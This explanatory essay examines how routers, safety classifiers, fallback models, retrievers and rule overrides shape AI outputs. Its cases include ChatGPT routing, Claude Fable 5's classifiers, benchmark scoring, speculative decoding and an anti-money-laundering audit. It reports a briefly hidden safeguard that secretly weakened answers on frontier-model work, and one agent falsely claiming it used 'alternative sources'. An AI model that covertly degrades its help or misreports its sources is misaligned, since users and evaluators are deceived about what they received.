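The classifier redirects 293 requests, about 2.9% of the traffic, and 198 of them, or about two thirds, are benign. If only 0.1% of requests were risky, the same classifier would still redirect about 2.1% of the traffic, but 95% of the redirected requests would be benign.

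A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more risky requests through. If it lowered the share of benign requests flagged to 0.5% and the share of risky requests caught to 80%, the classifier would redirect about 130 requests, 38% of them benign, and miss 20 risky requests instead of 5. Choosing between these settings requires a judgment about how many users it is acceptable to inconvenience to catch one more risky request, which can't be derived from the classifier's accuracy figures.

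The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. If each harmless message has a 2% chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has a 33% chance of at least one redirection. In practice the errors will cluster because messages in one conversation tend to share a topic, so a toxicologist might see a redirection every day while most users never see one.

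### OpenAI's routers

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a list of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 replaced the list with a router. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the name GPT-5 covered several models, including fast versions and slower "thinking" versions that reason at length before answering. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model.

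A user who received a poor answer could not tell whether GPT-5 was weak or the router had picked one of its weaker models. Outside experts had the same difficulty. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the router sometimes split one query between models, producing contradictions, but he told Goldman he could not confirm it. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, pointed out that GPT-4 might have used routing as well, since outsiders could not see inside it. OpenAI responded to the complaints by bringing back an older model, GPT-4o, for Pro users, and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

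Altman said that after the router launched, the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers using them rose from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The launch changed the models and the menu at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the router's effect. Still, the size of the increase suggests that most free users had previously stayed with whatever model they were given.

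In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could also switch to a stricter model when a message touched on what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "sensitive or emotional topics". The Decoder reported that the switch applied to single messages and that users received no notice, although ChatGPT would name the model if asked. One user's technical analysis found that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona. Others confirmed similar results, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often it happened across all traffic. Critics found the practice patronising and objected to its secrecy.

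Switching models between messages makes a conversation hard to interpret. A user who sees the tone change halfway through may think the model has reacted to what they wrote, when a different model has taken over. Switching also means no single model is responsible for the whole conversation.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. These users got the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI told WIRED, as relayed by The Decoder, that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said that slow reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users. Reasoning models also cost more to run, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

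Removing the router also meant that free and Go users' messages showing signs of distress were no longer sent to models designed to handle them. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. That may make the special routing unnecessary, but the scores don't show how the new model compares with the specialised models on those messages.

OpenAI applied safety routing to programmers' work in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber work. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it would sometimes reroute legitimate work or work unrelated to security.

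These checks initially applied to accounts, though OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. An affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Under an account-level check, what someone did on Monday can determine which model answers a harmless question on Tuesday. An investigator who replayed only Tuesday's question from a new account would get a different result and might conclude that the model was inconsistent.

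When OpenAI wrote the page, only an early test version of its command-line tool notified users of a switch between models, and the company promised to add notices to its other products within days.

### Visible and invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models with the same underlying weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs to train a competing model.

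When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and admitted that they would catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic, fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average.

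Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being moved to the weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had retrained Fable 5 in the meantime, so Anthropic had probably adjusted a classifier.

The handling of a flagged request also depended on where the user sent it. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received a refusal by default, and Opus 4.8 answered only if they had set up a fallback. The same classifier result could therefore lead to an answer in the app but a refusal in a developer's product.

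**The safeguard that users could not see.** Anthropic took a different approach to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. According to the passage, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and could work by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

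Unlike a visible fallback, which switches to another model, this safeguard changed how the same model answered. A label reading "Claude Fable 5" would therefore have been accurate but would still have hidden the decision. Users also could not test for the safeguard by comparing models, because the public had no version of Fable 5 without it.

Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard's existence on page 13 of a 319-page document. Anyone who read that page knew that some requests would get weaker answers, but no user could find out whether their own request was one of them.

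Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the affected share could be much larger. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. Organisations that build language models probably send far more than average, which would make the true share lower, but a machine-learning laboratory can still learn very little about its own risk from the 0.03% figure.

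Anthropic had separate arguments for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that classifiers would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

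Anthropic gave practical reasons for secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. With an invisible safeguard, Anthropic said, it could target more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

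Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned about the effect on people who apply AI to diseases such as cancer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the claim that safety is a pretext for monopoly. Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* within a day or so of the launch.

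Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters might frustrate users but that Anthropic had the right to impose them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". A review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that Anthropic could legitimately keep its model from competitors but that using a hidden method was a serious mistake.

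Anthropic faced a real trade-off, but it treated all false positives as equally harmful. When a harmless request visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, the user gets a worse answer and knows it. With an invisible safeguard, the user mistakes a deliberately weakened answer for the best Fable 5 can do. They might then abandon a sound approach or publish an incorrect measurement of the model's ability. Critics raised the measurement problem on behalf of academics who test models. A low rate of false positives doesn't help much if nobody outside the company can identify them.

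Anthropic reversed the policy late on the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. By 11 June it had revised the system card to match. It also warned that users might see more false positives, which it had hoped to avoid, while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

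In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, cutting biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin 2026). If the mix of requests stayed roughly the same, about 85% of the earlier blocks were on requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

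Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the current rules for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A narrow set of frontier-development tasks also triggers a visible fallback. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

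The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results, connected files and stored memories. Text that a user did not write and may not have seen can therefore trigger a switch. Users see a notice that a switch happened, but to find the cause they would need to know which text triggered it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists the same two destinations for cybersecurity and biology, along with verification programmes for professionals in both fields. It doesn't mention frontier model development, so that safeguard may or may not still apply to the newer model.

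### Fallback in benchmark scores

Benchmark organisations test models by name, and Fable 5 made it unclear what the name referred to. A test run with fallback on measures two models and a classifier. If the evaluator turns fallback off and counts each refusal as a failure, the score measures Fable 5 and the classifier. Neither method measures the ability of Fable 5 alone, because requests pass through the classifier first in both.

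Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The combination scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work. The classifiers were the same throughout, so the differences come from the subjects of the tests. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't conflict with the 8%, since ordinary users ask fewer graduate-level science questions than benchmarks contain.

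The evaluator Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5 because of the high rate of refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that this mainly affected, including GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the test's hardest subset. It scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. The higher score also appears on Vals AI's page, but the lower one comes only from the article.

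If both scores come from the same run, the 37.62-percentage-point gap between them represents questions that Fable 5 never answered and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. In that case, Opus wrote about two in five of the correct answers behind "Claude Fable 5, 93.18%". The 55.56% score doesn't measure Fable 5's scientific knowledge well either, because a blocked question doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. But it is a fair estimate of what a developer would have received without setting up a fallback.

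An average across many subjects can hide this. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to the same article.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both kinds of score directly for the later Fable 5.1, now with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Score if those tasks count as failures |
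|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, the percentages correspond to 60 successful tasks with fallback and 28 without, so more than half of the successes attributed to Fable 5.1 involved another model. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while the tasks that fell back to another model had a success rate of 16%. The classifier chose which tasks went into each group, and the flagged ones may have been harder, so this gap is not a reliable measure of the difference between the models.

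A fairer comparison gives every model the same unflagged tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks, made this comparison for Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without help from Opus, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This method isolates the model but leaves out the subjects that the classifiers cover, so it can't support a claim about Fable 5's ability in biology or security.

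The switch can also happen partway through a long task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments). A fallback model starts from that unfinished work, so it would be wrong to credit the final answer wholly to either model. In Anthropic's coding tool, the evaluators had to search a separate event log to learn that a switch had occurred.

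*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes pessimistically that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use, while a score with them could become outdated whenever Anthropic retunes them. Both points are correct, but they are a reason to publish the fallback rate, the date and both scores, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.1, rather than to give up on measurement. Fallback rates also need to be in the same units to be compared. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens. That figure can't be compared with the earlier 8% of tasks, because a short refusal and a long answer each count as one task but contain different numbers of tokens.

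### Speculative decoding: a small model writes, a large model decides

In the cases so far, a component that wrote none of the answer determined which model would write it. In the exact version of speculative decoding, by contrast, a small model produces most of the text but doesn't affect the probability of any particular text.

Language models write one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A large model is slow at this because it has to run once for every token. It can, however, check several proposed tokens in a single run. Speculative decoding uses this to save time:

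1. A small draft model proposes several tokens in a row.
2. The large target model calculates, in one run, the probabilities that it would have assigned at each position.
3. The software goes through the proposals in order and keeps each one with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target's probability for that token and q is the draft's.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had made too unlikely. It does so in proportion to the shortfall, p − q.
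5. If it keeps every proposal, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities. Then the process starts again.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The target model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives each 0.5.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model proposes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of keeping a proposal | 1 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 | |
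| Proposed and kept | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Final output | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The software keeps 80% of the drafted tokens. It rejects the other 20%, all of them B's, and replaces each with A, the only token to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. The output then follows the target model's probabilities exactly.

This result holds for any probabilities. The probability that the draft proposes a given token and the software keeps it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). If p is no greater than q, the token already has its target probability. Otherwise it is short by p − q. Because both models' probabilities sum to 1, the shortfalls over all tokens add up to the total probability of a rejection. Drawing replacements in proportion to the shortfalls therefore makes up each one exactly.

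Changing the draft model affects only the speed. If the draft probabilities were 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the software would keep seven in nine proposals of A and every proposal of B. It would again keep 80% of proposals overall and replace the rest with B, so the final probabilities would still be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The software would keep every proposal from a draft model that matched the target perfectly. It would reject most proposals from a very poor one, which might save no time.

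The causal tests give the same answer if the outcome is the probability of a given text. If the null policy for the draft model is that the target model writes every token itself, switching the draft model off leaves every probability unchanged, so its Shapley credit is zero. In a single run, however, changing only the draft while keeping the random numbers fixed may produce a different token. The draft can therefore be a but-for cause of a particular word without affecting that word's probability.

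The guarantee depends on the acceptance rule. Suppose engineers increase speed by keeping a drafted B with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. The software now keeps 90% of proposals, but the output probabilities become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which lie between the two models' own probabilities. Changing this one number in the serving software gives the draft model some influence over the answer, and a user would still see the same model name.

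## Retrieval and filtering: deciding what the model gets to see

Whichever model the router picks, other components control what that model reads, and they can determine the answer before the model runs. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual arrangement, engineers cut a collection of documents into short passages and convert each one into an embedding. The retriever compares the embedding of the user's question with those of the passages and adds the k most similar passages to the model's input. A ranker may first reorder a longer list using a slower, more accurate method. A filter may remove passages that are too old or that the user has no right to see. A limit on prompt length also acts as a filter, and in Chaughule and colleagues' first runs, a shortened prompt left the judge inactive.

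Suppose the refund desk's returns policy grows to eighty pages, and the judge receives only the four clauses most similar to the claim. A customer with a low fraud score writes on day forty that her kettle has stopped heating. Clause 12 limits returns to thirty days. Clause 57 allows a year for "latent defects", but the retriever ranks it ninth, so the judge doesn't receive it. The judge refuses the claim and cites clause 12. The gate confirms that clause 12 supports the refusal and lets it stand.

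Neither the judge nor the gate malfunctioned. If an investigator adds clause 57 to the judge's input and the shop then pays, the omission was a but-for cause of the refusal. The investigator couldn't discover this from a trace of the judge's input, because the clause isn't in it. They would need the retriever's full ranking, or at least the passages just below the cut-off.

### What a later stage cannot recover

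A stage that sees only the passed material cannot recover what an earlier stage dropped. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let D be the contents of the documents, P the passages that the retriever passes on and A the model's answer to a given question. If A depends on D only through P, then

I(D; A) ≤ I(D; P)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's answer cannot carry more information about the documents than the passages do, however the model processes them. Suppose half of all shops allow a year for latent defects, half don't, and the four retrieved clauses would look the same either way. A model that knows nothing else about the shop will be right about this shop's policy half the time at best, no matter how well it reasons.

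The limit doesn't apply if the model learned the policy in training or has a search tool that fetches more passages, because A then no longer depends on the documents only through P.

### How much retrieval and reading contribute

For questions that depend on one document, a simple formula separates the retriever's contribution from the model's:

accuracy = R·a + (1 − R)·b

R is the chance that the retriever returns the needed document, and a and b are the model's accuracy with and without that document.

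| | R | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Perfect reader | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Better retriever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Replacing the model with one that never misreads a document raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, while improving the retriever raises it by 24. The difference depends heavily on b. If the model could answer 70% of the questions without the document, accuracy would start at 0.82, and the better retriever would raise it only to 0.88.

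Measured values can be quite different from these. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) reports a combustion science test in which the retriever missed the right segment in 56.3% of cases. Accuracy was about 70% when the retriever found the segment (a) and about 50% when it didn't, or roughly 59% overall. Perfect retrieval would raise overall accuracy to 70% if a stayed the same. But a was 17 points below the study's theoretical ceiling, which the study attributes to the other segments returned with the right one, so a doesn't measure only the model's reading ability.

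Retrieval had a more modest effect in the question-answering pipeline that Gravara and colleagues tested. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, here from 0 to 100. Adding five retrieved passages raised F1 by 3.6 to 4.6 points for every pair of models. The best pair answered most questions well even without retrieval, scoring 87.6, and rose to 91.2 with it. Changing the pair of models shifted F1 by up to 4.5 points, about as much as retrieval did.

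F1 levelled off between five and ten retrieved passages, then fell as more irrelevant text entered the input. The best number of passages was five when the router sent most questions to the larger model and fifteen when it sent most to the smaller one. The retriever's measured contribution could therefore change with the routing threshold.

**Questions that need several facts.** Finding one relevant passage is much easier than finding every passage a question needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. When the retriever returned ten passages, they included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that models given incomplete evidence treat it as complete.

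On a sample of 50 questions, three leading models answered 44% to 60% correctly with ten retrieved passages. The same models scored 78% to 86% when given every needed article in full, along with twenty irrelevant ones. The gap partly reflects the difficulty of searching all 609 articles for the right passages, so it doesn't show that long inputs are inherently better. The models also answered many questions correctly without the full evidence, perhaps because they could guess the rest or didn't need every listed fact.

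When retrieval misses a passage, the model may also decline to answer, which can look like caution. In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues compared retrieval with full-paper input on the same eleven research papers. Models declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieval, versus 13% to 18% with the full papers. The test also included unanswerable questions, on which the extra refusals counted as correct, and this made the overall scores look tied.

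Researchers can check whether the retriever caused a wrong answer by running the same question twice, once with the retriever's passages and once with passages known to contain the answer. This is a better test than comparing questions where retrieval succeeded with questions where it failed, because the first group may be easier in other ways. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) supplies known passages in this way, a method called oracle retrieval, to systems that store summaries of past conversations. If a system still answers wrongly when given the right stored material, it may have lost the information when it wrote the summary. If it answers correctly, the retriever was at fault.

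*M4-RAG* (2025) reports 94% to 99% accuracy on multilingual questions about images when the model is given the right context. With the largest models, the best real retrieval methods reached only 64% to 74%. Hand-picked context may be cleaner than anything a search could return, so better retrieval would probably close only part of the gap.

### Two-stage recommenders

Online shops and video services can't run their best model on millions of items for every visitor. A fast first stage selects a small set of candidates, and a slower ranker orders them. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, divide the loss between the stages:

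total loss = (best item overall − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

If the best item in the catalogue is worth 10 to a user, the best candidate passed to the ranker is worth 6 and the item shown is worth 5, the first stage lost 4 and the ranker lost 1. In experiments with Amazon review data, the first stage caused most of the loss when it used few candidate generators. The ranker caused most of it when there were many generators, because the list of candidates usually included a good item. About one item in ten was a best possible choice, so ten generators picking at random from separate pools would include at least one about 65% of the time.

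*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) measured how much the choice of candidates limits a language model that ranks them. The test hides the last item each user chose and scores how near the top of the ranking it appears, from 0 to 1. If the first stage, which selects the candidates, leaves that item out, the user's score is 0, so the average score cannot exceed the share of users whose item reached the ranker. With 100 candidates, the first stage included the item for only 2% to 19% of users across eight datasets covering products, films and news.

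Some published evaluations avoid this limit by planting the right item among the candidates. On the beauty-product dataset, a language model scored 0.0856 with the right item planted and 0.0065 with the candidates that retrieval produced. Across three Amazon datasets, scores were 92% to 95% lower without planting.

Wang's experiments also contained a second filter, which wasn't visible in the retriever's settings. The retriever returned 100 candidates, but to save space, the prompts for most of the language models included only the first 30. For beauty products, this lowered the ceiling from 8.2% to 3.2%.

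Ranking was also a problem. The language models that saw 30 candidates reached no more than 16% of their own ceiling on beauty products, and no ranker significantly outperformed the lightweight method that had produced the list. Wang does not claim the same holds for production systems, which have richer data and often better retrieval. The test also counts only one item as correct per user, though the user might have been happy with others on the list.

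A shorter list gives similar results. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a list of 30 candidates contained the user's next item for only 11.9% to 23.4% of users. Merging several sources with equal weights lost 4% to 29% of the correct items in the original list, because items from weaker sources displaced them.

Improving the first stage by its own measure can also make the final result worse. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) describes a generator that finds popular items and scores well on retrieval tests. A rival generator finds rarer items that the ranker could turn into better recommendations. A team choosing by retrieval scores alone would pick the first. Chapagain proves that choosing this way can be arbitrarily bad for the final result, but the proof constructs a worst case and does not show how often one arises.

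The stage that loses the material can vary within one company. *PinEqualizer* (2026) traced new content through Pinterest's recommendation stages. In one part of the service, most of it disappeared at ranking, but in Search the loss began at retrieval. To confirm this, the team retrieved far more new content than usual for a small sample of searches and ran the existing relevance model on it. The model identified relevant items, which showed that the retriever had been leaving out relevant content that Pinterest already had.

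### Tracing an action to what the model read

An investigator may also want to know which of the things a model did read led to its action. *The Why Behind the Action* scores each piece of an agent's record, such as a user's message, a stored memory or a search result:

gain of piece i = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks for an update on a late delivery and the agent issues a refund instead. Suppose the probability of that refund is 0.02 after the customer's message. The probability rises to 0.40 when the agent retrieves a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings, then to 0.50 when the agent reads the delivery record. The memory's gain is log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, and the delivery record's is about 0.2.

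For each sentence in the high-scoring pieces, the method then measures how far the probability falls when the sentence is removed and how much of it remains when the sentence is used alone, and adds the two results. In eight cases with Llama-3.1-70B, all five human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence about 94% of the time. The scores therefore agree with people's reading of the record, but the annotators couldn't observe what had influenced the model either.

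The scores can still show that an agent's account of its sources is misleading. One agent searched for a report, failed to find it and wrote a training manual anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The highest score went to the user's request, which described the report's main findings.

A shift in probability is weaker evidence than an intervention. Its size depends on the order of the pieces, so if two memories both recommend refunds, the earlier one may account for nearly all of the shift. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" in its notes, the probability of a refund will jump at that note, although something earlier probably led the agent to write it.

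The method does intervene by removing a sentence, but only from a record that stops at the piece being examined, so the result doesn't show whether the whole run would have ended differently. To find out, an investigator would have to delete the memory, restart the agent from that point several times and count how often it still issued a refund.

### What produces a citation

A citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to see what produces the citation itself. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They focused on cases where the model was more likely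 to add a citation than to end the sentence in the first run, and more likely to end the sentence in the second.

They then used activation patching, which copies the activations of one part of the model from one run into the other. The effect is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5. The copied part has restored half of the difference.

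Citation depended on many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and many MLP layers, which process the information at each position. No single head or layer controlled it, although corrupting one particular head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Early in the process, the model detected that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document, and its citations relied heavily on that match.

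Van Dort and Heuss confirmed the role of these parts by scaling their outputs. Multiplying them by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of a related set by 0.6 removed nine of thirteen citations that should not have been there.

These interventions show what causes the model to cite, at least in one small model with short documents, but the researchers did not trace where its answers come from. On questions that required several documents, strengthening the same parts by the same amount raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

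The refund desk's gate has a related weakness. It checks whether the cited clause supports the refusal but not whether the clause led to it, so a judge that refused because of the fraud score and then found a suitable clause would pass.

### When the model does decide

If the judge receives both clause 12 and clause 57, it must decide whether a dead heating element counts as a latent defect. Two competent judges could disagree on the same passages, so here the choice of judge can determine the outcome.

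Reading the evidence can be a bigger problem than retrieving it. On *RECON* (2026), a benchmark that requires agents to combine facts from long records, retrieval systems answered 20.6% of questions correctly when they had all the evidence and 1.3% when they didn't. They had all the evidence for about 55% of questions. At these rates, perfect retrieval would raise accuracy from about 12% to 21%, while answering correctly whenever all the evidence was present would raise it to about 56%.

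A model can also override the text it is given. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in long texts and asked questions that required both. When the second fact contradicted common knowledge, correct answers fell from 79% to 72% for the model GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Knowledge from training may have interfered with the models' use of the text, although the contradiction may simply have confused them.

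An investigator can test whether an answer came from the model's memory or from retrieval by repeating the question twice, once without the key passage and once with the passage's claim reversed.

| Without the passage | With the passage edited | Likely source of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer follows the edit | The passage |
| Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | The model's memory |
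| Answer stays the same | Answer follows the edit | Either would have been enough |

The last row resembles the day-forty claim, which both the judge and the override would have refused. A test that only removes the passage would suggest that retrieval had no influence, but the model would have followed a different passage if the retriever had supplied one.

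## When a rule decides and a language model explains

In the Bitcoin pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, a language model writes justifications that cite financial regulations, but a fixed rule about wallet scores produces nearly all the flags.

### The parts of the pipeline

The pipeline runs on Elliptic++, a public dataset of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions and 822,000 wallets. Its features are anonymous, so a reader sees a list of numbers for each transaction without knowing what they measure. A case passes through these parts:

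1. **Detectors.** One neural network gives the transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
2. **Investigator.** A language model with a limited number of tool calls looks up the transaction and its neighbours. It can see the scores.
3. **Clause retriever.** A second agent searches six regulatory documents for relevant clauses. It removes any citation that does not match the retrieved text.
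4. **Judge.** A language model, Llama 3.1 8B in the standard set-up, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, then gives a verdict with reasons.
5. **Gate.** Another model call cancels a flag if the cited clauses do not support it. Its prompt contains no information about the transaction's behaviour.
6. **Override.** A rule flags the case, whatever the verdict so far, if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

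A flagged case becomes a suspicious activity report, the formal notice to the authorities, only if the transaction's own score is at least 0.70.

### Who gets the credit for the flags

The audit used 120 cases. Eighty were lawful transactions, half with a score above 0.5 and half below. The other 40 were "hard" cases, each involving a wallet labeled illicit. Elliptic++ labels a wallet illicit if it took part in any illicit transaction, so most of its other transactions may be lawful. Only eight of the 40 hard cases were illicit transactions.

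Chaughule and colleagues gave the models a 32,000-token context and ran the judge five times per case. They then calculated each component's Shapley credit, which is its average effect over all on/off combinations of the other components.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 | 0.587 |
| 80 lawful cases | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 | 0.493 |
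| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

The override's credit is about 94% of the total. That percentage understates how active the judge was, because the judge's credit and the gate's nearly cancel out. The judge flagged only lawful transactions, none of them hard cases, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

The override decided the outcomes, but not well. Its credit of 0.775 means it flagged 31 of the 40 hard cases. These were four of the eight illicit transactions and 27 of the 32 lawful ones.

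A separate test used 74 transactions whose wallets had no close links to the wallet model's training data. The pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of 48 lawful ones (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every flag came from the override. A simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction graph did considerably better on a larger set, though it had only 56 illicit examples to learn from. The data therefore seem to contain a useful signal that the single-wallet rule mostly misses.

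The rule did better on AMLworld, a set of simulated bank transfers. The pipeline flagged 7 of 20 laundering cases, 6 of them through a substitute override, and only 1 of 40 low-scoring lawful transfers. The judge alone flagged 1 of the 20 laundering cases.

### A judge without a verdict

In the audit's first runs, a shortened prompt left the judge inactive because nobody had set the context length. The server defaulted to one based on available memory and silently cut any prompt that didn't fit.

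When the researchers reran the 120 cases with a context of 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them. With 32,000 tokens, it returned a verdict every time. In the pipeline's final output, a missing verdict can look the same as a cleared transaction, since neither raises a flag.

The short context also changed the other credits. The override still had the largest, at +0.497, while the judge's was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's rose to +0.095. A gate that only cancels flags cannot have positive credit for them, so the truncation must have affected more than the judge.

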